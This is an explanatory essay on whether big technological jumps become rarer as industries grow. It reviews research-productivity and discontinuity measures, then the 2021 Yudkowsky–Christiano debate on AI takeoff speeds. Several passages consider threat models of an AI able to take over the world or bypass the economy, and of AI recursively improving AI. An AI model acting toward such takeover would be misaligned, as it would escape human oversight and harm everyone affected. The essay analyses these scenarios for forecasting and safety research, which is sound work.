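# Do large performance gains become harder to obtain as a technology industry scales?

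## What does it mean for gains to become harder?

As a technology becomes useful, it tends to attract more money and more researchers. Economists and forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have both asked how much progress this extra effort produces. The question has two parts, which people often confuse. The first is whether each further improvement takes more work than the last. The second is whether improvement still comes in sudden large leaps once an industry is large.

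Gains can become harder to obtain even while they keep arriving at the same pace, as computer chips show. For nearly half a century from the early 1970s, engineers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a regularity the industry calls Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) calculated that a doubling now took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

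### Four claims under one phrase

When people say that gains become harder as an industry grows, they may mean any of the following:

1. Each proportional gain (each further 10 percent, say) costs more research effort.
2. A smaller share of total progress comes in large jumps.
3. Small groups, or groups from outside the industry, are less able to overtake the leaders.
4. Progress as a whole slows down.

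None of these follows from another without extra assumptions. For example, suppose 100 researchers work on batteries for a decade. The energy that a kilogram of battery can store rises by 3 percent a year for nine years, then by 50 percent in the tenth year, when one laboratory tries a new chemistry. Storage roughly doubled over the decade, which took 1,000 researcher-years, and more than half of the improvement came in a single year.

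Batteries then become big business. In the second decade, 1,600 researchers work on the problem, and storage rises by 10 percent every year. Progress is faster than before, with storage doubling in a little over seven years. But the doubling takes about 11,600 researcher-years, more than eleven times as many as before, and the individual gains are smaller.

The example leaves open whether a small group could take the lead. If the 1,600 researchers are spread across forty firms of forty people, and every firm can read the others' patents, a newcomer with one good idea might well lead for a year. If 1,500 of them work for a single firm that keeps its methods secret, the newcomer probably won't. Expensive gains can also arrive in large steps. If every advance needs a new and more expensive factory, the cost per gain could climb for decades while each gain still arrived all at once, when the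 factory opened.

So a finding about one of the four claims is only weak evidence about the others. Data on the number of researchers can show that gains take more research effort, but we have to count large jumps to learn whether the next one has become less likely.

### Measuring the cost of a gain

Economists measure the effort that gains require by research productivity, the proportional improvement that each unit of research effort yields. For chips, this is the yearly growth rate of density divided by the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues write the growth rate as research productivity times the number of researchers. If growth holds steady while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. This result follows from the definition and does not explain why productivity fell.

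Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker to get the number of "effective researchers", meaning the number of such workers the budget could have hired. They use this measure because a count of researchers would miss what firms spend on equipment.

Research productivity is constant, in the sense used here, if a fixed staff can sustain the same percentage growth indefinitely. This is quite a demanding baseline for judging whether gains have become harder. If a laboratory of unchanging size added the same number of transistors to its chips each year, its research productivity would be falling, because each addition would be a smaller percentage of the total.

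### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance that is well above the earlier trend. Its size is the number of years of progress, at the old rate, that it delivers at once. If a measure that had been rising by 10 points a year gains 60 points in one year, it has made six years of progress in one and is five years ahead of trend.

*Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, uses the same subtraction. In its worked example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year stands at 600 and reaches 800 five years later. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity of ten years or more substantial and one of a hundred years or more large.

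Under this definition, if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up all the expected progress in a day, the discontinuity is zero, because the measure is where the past trend predicted it would be. An industry can also accelerate a great deal without a single large discontinuity. If the measure above starts rising by 20 points a year instead of 10, the first faster year puts it only one year ahead, and after two surprises in a row AI Impacts generally adopts the faster rate as the new trend.

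Measuring gains in years of progress also makes fast industries look smooth. Chip density doubles every two years, so a chip that got ten years ahead of trend within one year would have to be about 45 times as dense as last year's. In an industry that improves by 1 percent a year, a 12 percent gain would be enough. If ten-year jumps turn out to be rare in fast-moving industries, part of the reason is that they require much larger gains there.

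A technology's first appearance needs to be treated separately from later gains. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) gives the example of a brand of scooter. The number of these scooters went from zero to one on the first day of production, which counts as infinitely many years of progress on that measure. AI Impacts sets such cases aside as common and mostly uninteresting, and argues that an invention that really mattered would also show up as a jump in some older, broader measure, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

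### The choice of unit

Both definitions depend on the unit in which one records progress, and the choice can reverse the conclusion.

Bloom and colleagues count ideas as proportional improvements, so a new idea raises output, on average, by some percentage rather than by a fixed amount. This is the usual practice in growth economics. They admit that the definition is convenient and that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

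For chips, the difference between measuring gains proportionally and absolutely is enormous. Doubling every two years for forty years multiplies density about a million times, so the number of transistors added to a chip each year also grows about a million-fold. With 18 times as many researchers, each one adds more than 50,000 times as many transistors as a researcher did in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18 on the proportional measure but rose by a factor of 50,000 on the absolute one. The proportional measure is the right one for asking whether exponential growth can continue. The absolute measure may be more useful to someone waiting for chips to reach a fixed level, such as the level needed to run a particular program.

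Scores with a ceiling cause a different problem, and AI researchers use a lot of them. Suppose four successive programs take a test with a maximum of 100 points:

| Program | Score | Points gained | Rise over previous score | Errors divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | – | – | – |
| Second | 75 | 25 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Third | 90 | 15 | 20% | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 97 | 7 | 8% | 3.3 |

Gains are shrinking when measured in points or percentages, but growing when measured in errors, since each program cuts mistakes by a larger proportion than the one before. Doublings cannot measure progress here, because a score above 50 out of 100 cannot double. The right measure depends on how the program will be used. A firm that wants to run it without supervision should probably look at the errors.

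The size of a discontinuity also depends on the unit and on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was a nineteenth-century steamship far larger than any ship before it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) puts it around 400 years ahead of trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been growing hyperbolically, meaning that the percentage growth rate was rising.

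AI Impacts' researchers choose the curve by judgment, usually a linear or an exponential one, and call a jump "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend. They also try several units where they can. AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program that many people regard as a breakthrough, was less than ten years ahead of trend whether they used its error rate, the logarithm of that rate or its inverse. This is some reassurance that the result doesn't depend on the choice of unit, though the earlier trend rested on only two years of competition results.

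Whether gains become harder also depends on what is measured. A new cotton gin might change the amount of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries, all by different amounts. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander's account of a debate about AI, describes a hypothetical machine whose effective IQ triples every year. Although the growth rate is constant, the rise from 5 to 15 results only in somebody publishing a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely.

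In comments quoted by Astral Codex Ten, readers of the debate argued over the GPT series of language models. One pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued the existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. Another replied that no one could tell from the measure what score would make a model useful. Both points can be true, so a claim that AI progress is smooth or sudden means little until someone names the measure.

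### Where the question arose for AI

An earlier round of the debate that Alexander described took place in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether an AI revolution would take decades, like industrialisation, or somewhere between a few hours and a few years. In late 2021 Yudkowsky resumed the debate with Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), who had defended the gradual side in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. "Takeoff" is the participants' term for the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, published the chat logs of their exchanges, which run from September to November.

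Much of the disagreement was about the effect of scale. Christiano expects a large, well-funded industry to miss few big improvements, while Yudkowsky expects that an approach few people are pursuing can still leap ahead. Christiano proposed a test based on world output, which currently doubles about every 25 years. He expects it to double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. According to Astral Codex Ten, though, he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

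The most obvious difference is how much warning people get. If AI improves gradually, people will live with alarming but weaker systems before very capable ones exist, and they can test those systems and involve governments. The drawback, according to Astral Codex Ten, is that competition among many companies and states would then determine the outcome, with no single point of control. After a sudden jump, whoever had the first very capable system might control what followed. Just before the jump, conventional opinion could still put it thirty years away, so any precautions would have to be developed in advance, without trial and error.

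Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, concluded that people should push for a slow takeoff where they have any influence, because it leaves more time for safety work. They also concluded that today's safety research should focus on a fast takeoff. Less safety work will get done in that case, so each extra piece is likely to matter more.

How gains become harder also affects forecasting. If large jumps are rare, a forecaster can extend the trend in past systems' performance and expect the next systems to fall near it, but rising costs limit this method. Chip density kept to a steady trend because the number of researchers kept growing, so a forecaster who extends a similar trend is also assuming that research budgets will keep growing. Progress may slow when funding runs short, even in an industry that has never seen a discontinuity.

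By 2026, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had signed, with others, a statement that the leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced the statement in his newsletter.

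## Why would large jumps become rarer as an industry grows?

Christiano's argument is mostly about how people behave when there is money to be made, and very little of it is specific to AI. In a November 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, he reduced it to two claims. First, when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, a giant jump would surprise him, and he doesn't expect such jumps to make up most of the progress. Second, when a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. He offered both as descriptions of what typically happens, so a single exception doesn't refute them.

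If both claims hold, large jumps should be rarest where they would be most valuable. If an idea could cut the cost of steel by three-quarters and a small team could test it within a year, somebody would probably have tested it already. People have less reason to look for a fourfold gain in a program that plays an obscure board game.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed Christiano's 2018 essay that September, Christiano made two separate claims. The first was that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. The second was that people would spend enormous sums on every technology relevant to powerful AI. He estimated that research spending at the time was roughly $100 billion a year on computer hardware and $10 billion on AI, and guessed that it would reach trillions before AI transformed the economy. If that money went to the wrong kind of AI, the right kind could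 still be easy to improve because people would have spent little on it.

Yudkowsky suggested that an AI system might not work at all until its builders learned one missing technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he didn't expect it at the state of the art, where leading projects have already made the easy improvements. A weak team can quadruple its score by copying a known technique without changing the best score in the world.

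### Fifty groups and one large idea

A simple model shows how much the number of research groups could matter. Suppose an untried idea would multiply performance by four, and each group independently has a 10 percent chance of trying it in any given year. With one group, the idea has a 90 percent chance of remaining untried after one year and a 59 percent chance after five. With fifty groups, the chance that it remains untried after one year is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A newcomer to the larger field would therefore almost always find that another group had already tried the idea.

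The calculation assumes that the groups choose independently. Real groups read the same papers, hire from the same universities and may reject an idea for the same reason. If the fifty groups think so alike that they are equivalent to five independent ones, the idea's chance of lasting the year rises from 0.5 percent to 59 percent.

Even with independence, the model does not show that jumps become rarer. With more groups, someone still finds the fourfold gain, only sooner. If one such idea becomes possible every ten years, then in the long run a field with one group and a field with fifty will both make one such jump every ten years. On average, the lone group will have about one large idea left to find, while the fifty groups will have about a fiftieth of one.

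Explaining smaller jumps requires an assumption about the rest of the field's progress. Fifty groups also find many small improvements, which speed up the field, so a given jump equals fewer years of progress. A fourfold gain equals about 28 years of progress at 5 percent a year, but less than four years if the groups have raised the rate to 50 percent. The gain may also arrive gradually, because new ideas tend to work badly at first.

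### New technologies usually start out worse

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed adds a financial reason. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then raising half as much six months earlier for an AI that would merely transform the world would almost certainly have been worthwhile, because the earlier investor would have had six months of enormous profits.

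Christiano applied the same reasoning to new methods in a reply to a reader beneath his November exchange with Yudkowsky. He wrote that a new kind of technology is usually worse than the one it will replace, and that it takes work to catch up. In a small field nobody pays attention until it takes the lead, but in a big field people usually notice well before then and start investing a significant fraction of what the old technology receives. His examples included solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning, the method behind most current AI.

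Suppose an established method improves by 10 percent a year, while a new one starts at a tenth of its performance and doubles every year:

| Year | Old method | New method | Best available | Rise in best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 40 | 121 | 10% |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 133 | 10% |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | 160 | 20% |
| 5 | 161 | 320 | 320 | 100% |

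Someone who tracks only the best available performance will see three years of ordinary progress, a slightly better fourth year, and then a doubling in year five that puts performance about seven years ahead of its old trend. If they tracked both methods, they could work out in year two that the new one would probably take the lead in year four. Christiano expects many people in a valuable field to track both.

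So he allows for abrupt acceleration and mainly denies that it will come without warning. He expects the same pattern when AI overtakes human workers. As he told Yudkowsky in September, total output is the sum of a human part and a faster-growing AI part, so the growth rate changes fairly quickly around the point where the two are equal. The pace after that depends on how long AI takes to become twice as useful, which he guessed would be about a year.

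There could be little warning before a jump. The reader Christiano was answering agreed that new ideas tend to change the rate of progress more than its level. In software, though, an idea can quickly become a working product because processors and operating systems already handle most of the details. Secrecy also shortens the warning. Christiano noted that a private project might put in twenty person-years of work before announcing anything, so outsiders would see a jump where its staff had seen gradual progress. He thought this was becoming less common.

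### Innovation and industry

In another of the September conversations, with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, who also works on forecasting AI, Yudkowsky asked whether AGI would be more like an innovation or more like a measure of performance across a large industry. Christiano accepted this as a fair description of their disagreement. An innovation in this sense is a new device that a few people are trying to get working, while an industry has many people spending heavily to improve something that already works. Christiano claims that innovations rarely have big effects while they are still innovations, because they start small and have turned into industries by the time they matter.

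Yudkowsky's example of an innovation was the Wright Flyer, the first successful powered aeroplane. Christiano replied that aeroplanes had to get much better before they were important, and that flying became more of an industry as they improved. He also thought this explained why so few people had been working on powered flight. An invention that won't be useful for years attracts little money, so it can leap ahead of a trend that hardly anybody relies on.

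The atomic bomb is much harder to fit into this account, because it mattered as soon as it existed. Christiano called it the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. He noted that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and that the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's spending on munitions. He also estimated that it would have taken a few more years and a few tens of billions more before the bomb significantly improved destruction per dollar. These points make it unlikely that a small outsider could have done the same, but the bomb was still a large jump.

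Most fields lie somewhere between the two extremes. In November Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play, and Christiano placed several areas of AI in order from least to most crowded:

1. learning Atari games from very little play, as EfficientZero did
2. language modelling in 2016
3. computer vision in 2014
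4. language modelling in 2021
5. computer vision in 2021

He put anything close to transformative AI (AI that would remake the world economy) far beyond the end of this list. He estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry. Language modelling and computer vision each appear on it twice because they became more crowded, so a jump that was unsurprising in 2014 or 2016 might have been quite surprising by 2021.

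Christiano said that the chance of a jump falls gradually along this scale and never reaches zero. It depends on how fast the field was already improving, how many people had been trying to improve that particular measure, and how large the new project is. As a rough estimate, he would have given a new project a 10 to 20 percent chance of making big progress if DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had seriously tried to get AI to learn Atari games from little play in a project of similar size and made no progress.

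His standard for smooth progress is also fairly loose. He said a new design that halved the time needed to train a model was normal for Google's researchers in 2021. He expected such gains to shrink eventually, but not by 2024.

### Why broad measures are smoother than their parts

Progress can also look smooth because a measure combines many technologies. Suppose an index is the average of a hundred equally important technologies, and one of them suddenly improves fourfold. The index rises by 3 percent, whereas an index of only four technologies would rise by 75 percent.

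Progress within a single technology also becomes steadier when many separate advances contribute to it. If a field makes one advance a year, and the size of each advance typically differs from the average by as much as the average itself, progress will be very erratic. With a hundred independent advances a year, the larger and smaller ones mostly balance out, and the yearly total typically varies by only about 10 percent. Christiano and colleagues discussed this effect in relation to deep learning, which Christiano thought was already becoming more predictable as each design change mattered less.

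Yudkowsky agrees that averaging smooths growth but draws a different conclusion from it. World output is among the smoothest measures he knows, because it sums many small things and because a breakthrough at one stage of production leaves bottlenecks at the others. So he expects output to stay smooth until an AI can bypass the ordinary economy. If he is right, we could learn very little about the AI systems in an economy from the smoothness of its total output.

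### Where does a field end?

A commenter on the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky on the forum LessWrong objected that the argument's predictions depend on where one draws the boundary of a field. When the Wright brothers succeeded, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight as a whole, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. When a small start-up beats a large software company, one can always say that nobody else was working on that exact problem. If a small group built transformative AI using some new "Technology X", a defender of Christiano could say that AI was crowded but Technology X was not.

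Christiano answered by defining the industry by its task. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology quickly overtook the best existing method at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money. He wrote that this sometimes happens but accounts for a minority of progress. His answer solves most of the problem, since anyone can name a task and count the people working on it before a jump occurs. It also suggests how to treat the Wright Flyer, which was a leap in heavier-than-air flight but didn't overtake any existing means of transport.

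Another reader replied that narrow fields should be jumpier because they average over fewer things. A successful start-up is large compared with a person but small compared with the world, and no company had yet grown from nothing to a trillion-dollar value in under a decade. An AI project that could rival the rest of the world's output would have to be a surprise on the scale of trillions of dollars.

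The objector accepted this but asked how to weight the parts. The Manhattan Project might be a small jump when averaged over every branch of military technology, but its own branch turned out to matter far more than most. If a few discoveries are vastly more important than the rest, an average weighted by importance will still show large jumps.

A third reader defended Christiano by looking at start-ups as a group. If they earned investors 100 percent while the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, investors would clearly be overlooking something. If they earned 10 percent, including the failures, that would look like an ordinary reward for risk. The objector replied that this argument is about expected progress, which can be smooth even when actual progress isn't. Investors can fairly price a hundred start-ups that are each unlikely to succeed, and the one that does succeed will still be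 a jump.

The reader who had defended averaging also proposed describing a field by two numbers, the lumpiness of its available discoveries and the amount of effort that goes into finding them. At any given lumpiness, more effort makes progress smoother. But if the discoveries are lumpy enough, progress could stay jumpy even with trillions of dollars of spending. In the fifty-group model, the number of groups represents effort and the fourfold gain represents lumpiness. Adding groups makes the discovery happen sooner, but the gain is still fourfold. The reader suspected that practical details usually help to smooth progress, since even a brilliant idea raises many small problems, some easier than expected and some harder.

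Defining a field by its task stops people from redrawing the boundary after a jump, but it doesn't show whether AI still has a very large discovery to come, so part of the objection stands. Christiano's argument is about effort, and he relies on the historical record to judge how lumpy progress is. He pointed out that one could tell the story of Technology X about fusion reactors, solar panels or rockets, so if such stories often came true, past technologies should show many sudden leaps.

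### Do small gains attract the crowds?

The objector also suggested that the causation might be reversed. A field with many small improvements available can employ a lot of people, because ordinary researchers can contribute and the work reliably pays. If only a few large improvements are available, few people can help and the field stays small. Large fields would then progress smoothly because of the kind of improvements available to them, and growth alone wouldn't make a field's progress smoother. We could infer from the large number of people in AI what today's improvements are like, but not whether a different sort of discovery is coming.

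Christiano's claim about money is a partial answer. If people enter a field because of how much money it could make, some fields will become crowded before anyone knows whether their discoveries are large or small. Investors put money into self-driving cars long before the cars could replace human drivers. Both causes probably operate, in which case comparing crowded fields with empty ones will exaggerate how much crowding smooths progress. Following one field as it grows is a better test, though the kind of discovery still available may change over that time.

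### What would count against Christiano?

In the comments on his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10 to 20 percent. He had meant the threshold in his test of world output to be unprecedented, but a reader pointed out that one set of estimates contained two comparable accelerations from around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano conceded the mistake but remained somewhat sceptical of the estimates.

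He said that "big AI applications achieved by clever insights in domains that aren't crowded" would seriously challenge his view. One example would be if the EfficientZero paper proved crucial to making robots work, even though much larger teams with over $100 million in funding were already working on that problem. A single clear example would seriously challenge his view if it came from a field a few orders of magnitude short of transformative AI, and could show that he was wrong if the field were closer still.

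In a September conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly changed their minds.

Yudkowsky had earlier posted a graph of AI results as possible evidence for Christiano. He argued that if EfficientZero was only weak evidence against Christiano, the graph should count for little too, because most of its results weren't highly profitable either. Christiano replied that most things people work on a lot do improve gradually, and that he would rather make predictions in advance. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name a future event that would test Christiano's view, he was told that today's world is too unlike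 the conditions Christiano expects. Christiano then offered to bet on almost anything in AI, including benchmark scores, industrial robots and which company would reach a goal first.

But Christiano couldn't always say how much a jump would surprise him. Yudkowsky asked about a company suddenly producing very good machine translation. Christiano thought it quite plausible that ten competent people could significantly outperform Google Translate. He would need to know how many people Google had working on translation, and how much money it made from it, before he could say whether that would count against his view.

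## How could an unexplored approach still overtake a large industry?

Christiano's argument is mostly about how many people are looking for improvements, while Yudkowsky's starts with what improvements there are to find. A much better way to build AI may or may not exist, and spending more on the present way won't change that. More money makes it more likely that somebody tries the better way soon, but only if some of the money reaches people who would think of trying it.

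Yudkowsky set out much of this case on 14 September 2021, in a running commentary on Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* that MIRI (2021) published that November. In a later exchange with Christiano, he said that even jerky progress has to look slow almost all of the time. If progress is jerky, Christiano's view would give slightly better predictions in most weeks, and Yudkowsky's would make up the difference once every year or two. A single year without a leap in AI is therefore weak evidence against Yudkowsky's view.

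### Two groups out of fifty

In the earlier model, fifty groups chose independently, and the fourfold idea had almost no chance of going untried for the year. Now suppose that forty-eight of the groups are refining the same approach and would never try the fourfold idea. The other two each still have a 10 percent chance of trying it, so the probability that neither does is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81.

| Groups in the industry | Groups looking elsewhere | Chance the idea is untried after one year | After five years |
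|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | almost zero |
| 50 | 2 | 81% | 35% |
| 500 | 2 | 81% | 35% |
| 500 | 20 | 12% | 0.003% |

If the industry grows tenfold but every newcomer joins the shared approach, the idea is no more likely to be discovered than before. If 4 percent of the newcomers look elsewhere, as 4 percent of the original groups did, someone will probably discover it within a year. The number of people in an industry is therefore a poor measure of how widely it searches. Growth could even reduce the search if high pay in the mainstream draws in one of the two outside groups. Whether research topics actually narrow as fields grow has to be settled with data.

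The correlation also affects how many large ideas are possible but not yet found at any time. If one becomes possible every ten years, the average number not yet found will be about 0.5 with two outside groups, compared with 0.02 with fifty independent groups.

### How long can people overlook something?

In November 2021, Yudkowsky used machine translation as one of his examples. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide worked on it, and that most were applying existing techniques to another language or making some tiny change that beat the record by 1.2 percent. He thought GPT-3 seemed to understand text well enough that very good translation must be within reach, but that people could fail to notice this for an arbitrarily long time. In a conversation with Christiano and Cotra, he partly blamed incentives, arguing that there may be many more valuable ideas to find but that employers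 mostly pay researchers for work with a predictable return.

Christiano pointed out that if people can overlook good ideas indefinitely, they can also overlook the decisive idea in AI, in which case powerful AI will come from the slow, boring progress of a company like Google. The fifty-group model has the same problem. If the shared approach improves by 50 percent a year, it quadruples in about three and a half years, and there is a 49 percent chance that the two outside groups still won't have tried the fourfold idea by then.

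An unexplored approach could still overtake the industry if the shared approach stops improving, which Yudkowsky expects. He thinks techniques saturate, so further training helps only after somebody finds a new one. He expected AGI to need at least one more insight as big as the one that first made very deep networks trainable, and perhaps two to four. If so, the mainstream won't reach AGI by waiting for its current techniques to improve.

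EfficientZero, the Atari-playing program, is a small example of a good idea being neglected. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who joined the exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky, was puzzled that DeepMind hadn't already used one of EfficientZero's main techniques, which people had been discussing since about 2018. A friend at DeepMind told her that DeepMind had tried it before becoming interested in learning from little data. It hadn't helped, and DeepMind seems to have ignored it for a while. But DeepMind published similar work almost immediately after EfficientZero appeared, so the neglect lasted a few years at most.

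Yudkowsky also argued from financial markets, where the rewards for noticing something early are enormous. In September 2021, share prices fell sharply over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property developer, several weeks after he had read about those troubles. He thought markets had also reacted late to Covid and to bad mortgages. Far more people can trade shares than can enter the semiconductor industry, so he saw no reason to expect wise investors to make AI's economic impact arrive early and smoothly.

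In their conversation, Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that the market had drifted down 2.5 percent over two weeks before it fell another 1.5 percent. Yudkowsky said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande. Even on his reading, the investors were weeks late. If a new method takes years to catch up with an old one, investors who are a few weeks late will still fund it heavily long before it takes the lead. The delay matters much more if the method goes from useless to dominant within months.

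### Nearly finished technologies

Yudkowsky thinks such abrupt changes are quite possible. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued against the intuition that an early version with 95 percent of a technology should have at least 10 percent of its impact. He asked which earlier company had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10 percent of Amazon's market value. He also couldn't think of a cryptocurrency from a year before Bitcoin that used 95 percent of the same ideas and handled 10 percent as many transactions.

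Yudkowsky's clearest physical example is a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons is the size of the last times a multiplication factor. If a million neutrons go through 10,000 generations, a factor of 0.999 leaves about 45, while a factor of 1.001 produces about 22 billion. He used this comparison for AI that improves AI, but the same arithmetic applies to anything whose output goes back in as input.

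Thresholds can also come from the way people use a technology. Yudkowsky argued that a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations has almost no economic value. He acknowledged that such cars would be valuable in a new city with fenced roads and no other traffic, but nobody was building such a city. Sometimes the obstacle is a different step in the process. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when testing and approval take most of the time.

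Steady technical progress can take a product across a threshold from useless to useful. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A program that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will finish about one job in 38,000. At 99 percent it finishes 37 percent of jobs, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent. Each program makes a tenth as many errors per step as the one before, but a customer would find the first useless and the other two useful.

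How often this happens depends on how much harm mistakes do. If a person can quickly check the result, a program that finishes 37 percent of jobs is already worth paying for. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, Carl Shulman, another participant in the 2021 discussions, listed large parts of the American economy that could use imperfect AI without much interference from regulators, including factories, warehouses and software. He argued that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could relay a machine's advice.

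The commercial examples are weaker evidence than the reactor. Online shoppers and currency users tend to gather in one place, so a rival can work almost as well as the winner and still have hardly any business. No company with nearly all of Amazon's ideas is a tenth of its size, but that doesn't show that a shop with 95 percent of those ideas would have been bad.

### Aeroplanes and software companies

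Yudkowsky used the Wright Flyer to make a similar point about thresholds. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. He also doubted that anyone in 1903 could have predicted the flight by studying the travel industry. The flight needed no new kind of steel, and in his view it simply happened one day, and people later fitted it into a grand story about transport.

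Christiano's answer was that the Wright Flyer mattered little until it became much better. Cotra restated this by comparing two measures of progress. Many people were trying to reduce the cost of travelling a mile, and the first flight did not reduce it. Hardly anyone was trying to increase how high a machine could fly. She thought Christiano would say that the AI equivalent of the first flight had already happened.

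Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, replied that how bad a prototype is depends largely on the physics of the technology. The Flyer was feeble, but another invention might be powerful from the start. So the example shows only that a leap past one threshold (flying at all) can come long before a leap past another (being worth buying a ticket for).

Software companies are a better test of whether small groups can beat rich ones. Yudkowsky said he couldn't reconcile Christiano's view with the industry's history between 1980 and 2000. As he remembered it, small start-ups made better products than Microsoft, which tried to crush them by other means. He admitted that this was the common wisdom of Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. He agreed that such upsets had become much rarer but blamed changes in regulation.

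Christiano answered in general terms, without going through the history. He argued that companies can raise money and hire people, so large coalitions systematically beat small ones. AI also needs hardware. He estimated that a year of software progress was worth about as much as doubling the hardware, so even a team with better ideas would need a lot of computers. In the comments on his exchange with Yudkowsky, he added that it seemed rare to him for start-ups to make rapid, unpredictable progress towards a technological goal, and that those that did accounted for very little of total progress.

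A reader who mostly agreed with Christiano pointed out that a handful of people can make a video game that earns tens of millions of dollars, while a company that wants to build self-driving cars must first raise billions from investors. The reader still suspected that the first transformative AI would look more like a surprise hit from a small studio.

Neither side named the start-ups it had in mind, so this evidence doesn't settle much. Christiano's view allows for a small firm to outdo Microsoft at something Microsoft had barely tried. To challenge that view, Yudkowsky would need cases in which the large firm had worked hard on the same product.

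### From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's most frequent example is human evolution. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of humans' brain technology but far less than 10 percent of their impact. Astral Codex Ten adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. The first increase made little difference to the world, while the second came with language, mathematics and eventually spaceships.

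Natural selection can add only a limited number of genes in that time, so Yudkowsky infers that a fairly small change to a brain produced a huge range of abilities at once. Brains that had evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans could also design nuclear power stations. He argues that if a small change can improve brains this much, the same may be true of AI designs.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to accumulate culture. When nothing selects for a trait, easy improvements to it can go unused, and progress is fast once selection starts. AI companies will be trying to make useful systems all along, so they should collect the easy improvements as they appear. Astral Codex Ten compares the chimpanzee to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Sales leap when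 it opens one, but a company that cared about profit would have done so years earlier.

Yudkowsky responded by imagining natural selection replaced by investors who want faster animals and copy successful competitors. A thousand years ago, they would have invested in cheetahs because no human could run as fast, but humans later built cars that were faster still. In the same way, he thought, investors might invest heavily in factory robots while a separate line of research, still useless for running a factory, was leading to AGI.

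Christiano accepted most of the cheetah analogy but said that it left out the important step. He expects that, probably for years before an AI can take over the world, a mediocre version will be extremely valuable for research and development, and that this value alone would attract investment. The analogy has no equivalent stage, in which a partly developed human helps to breed better cheetahs.

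The timing of the decisive change to brains is also in some doubt. Yudkowsky pointed out that elephants have much bigger brains than humans, so size alone can't explain human intelligence, and that dinosaurs never developed anything similar. Cotra objected that this was evidence for an innovation somewhere between dinosaurs and primates. Yudkowsky agreed that his view didn't require a major one between chimpanzees and humans. Cotra later asked why the corresponding innovation in AI should then still be in the future, since it could have been the invention of neural networks decades ago.

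Shulman and Yudkowsky also discussed the explanation that primates have better hardware. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 40 times as heavy, but a primate brain is only about 13 times as heavy. The human cortex has three times as many neurons as an elephant's, which weighs twice as much. If packing in more neurons explains most of the human advantage, human evolution looks a lot like what AI companies already do when they build larger models. Shulman admitted that he didn't find the explanations fully satisfying.

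The example shows that a process can improve something for a very long time and then produce abilities that nobody would have predicted from the earlier versions. But it is much weaker evidence about what happens when thousands of people are deliberately looking for those abilities.

### What do bridges have to do with algorithms?

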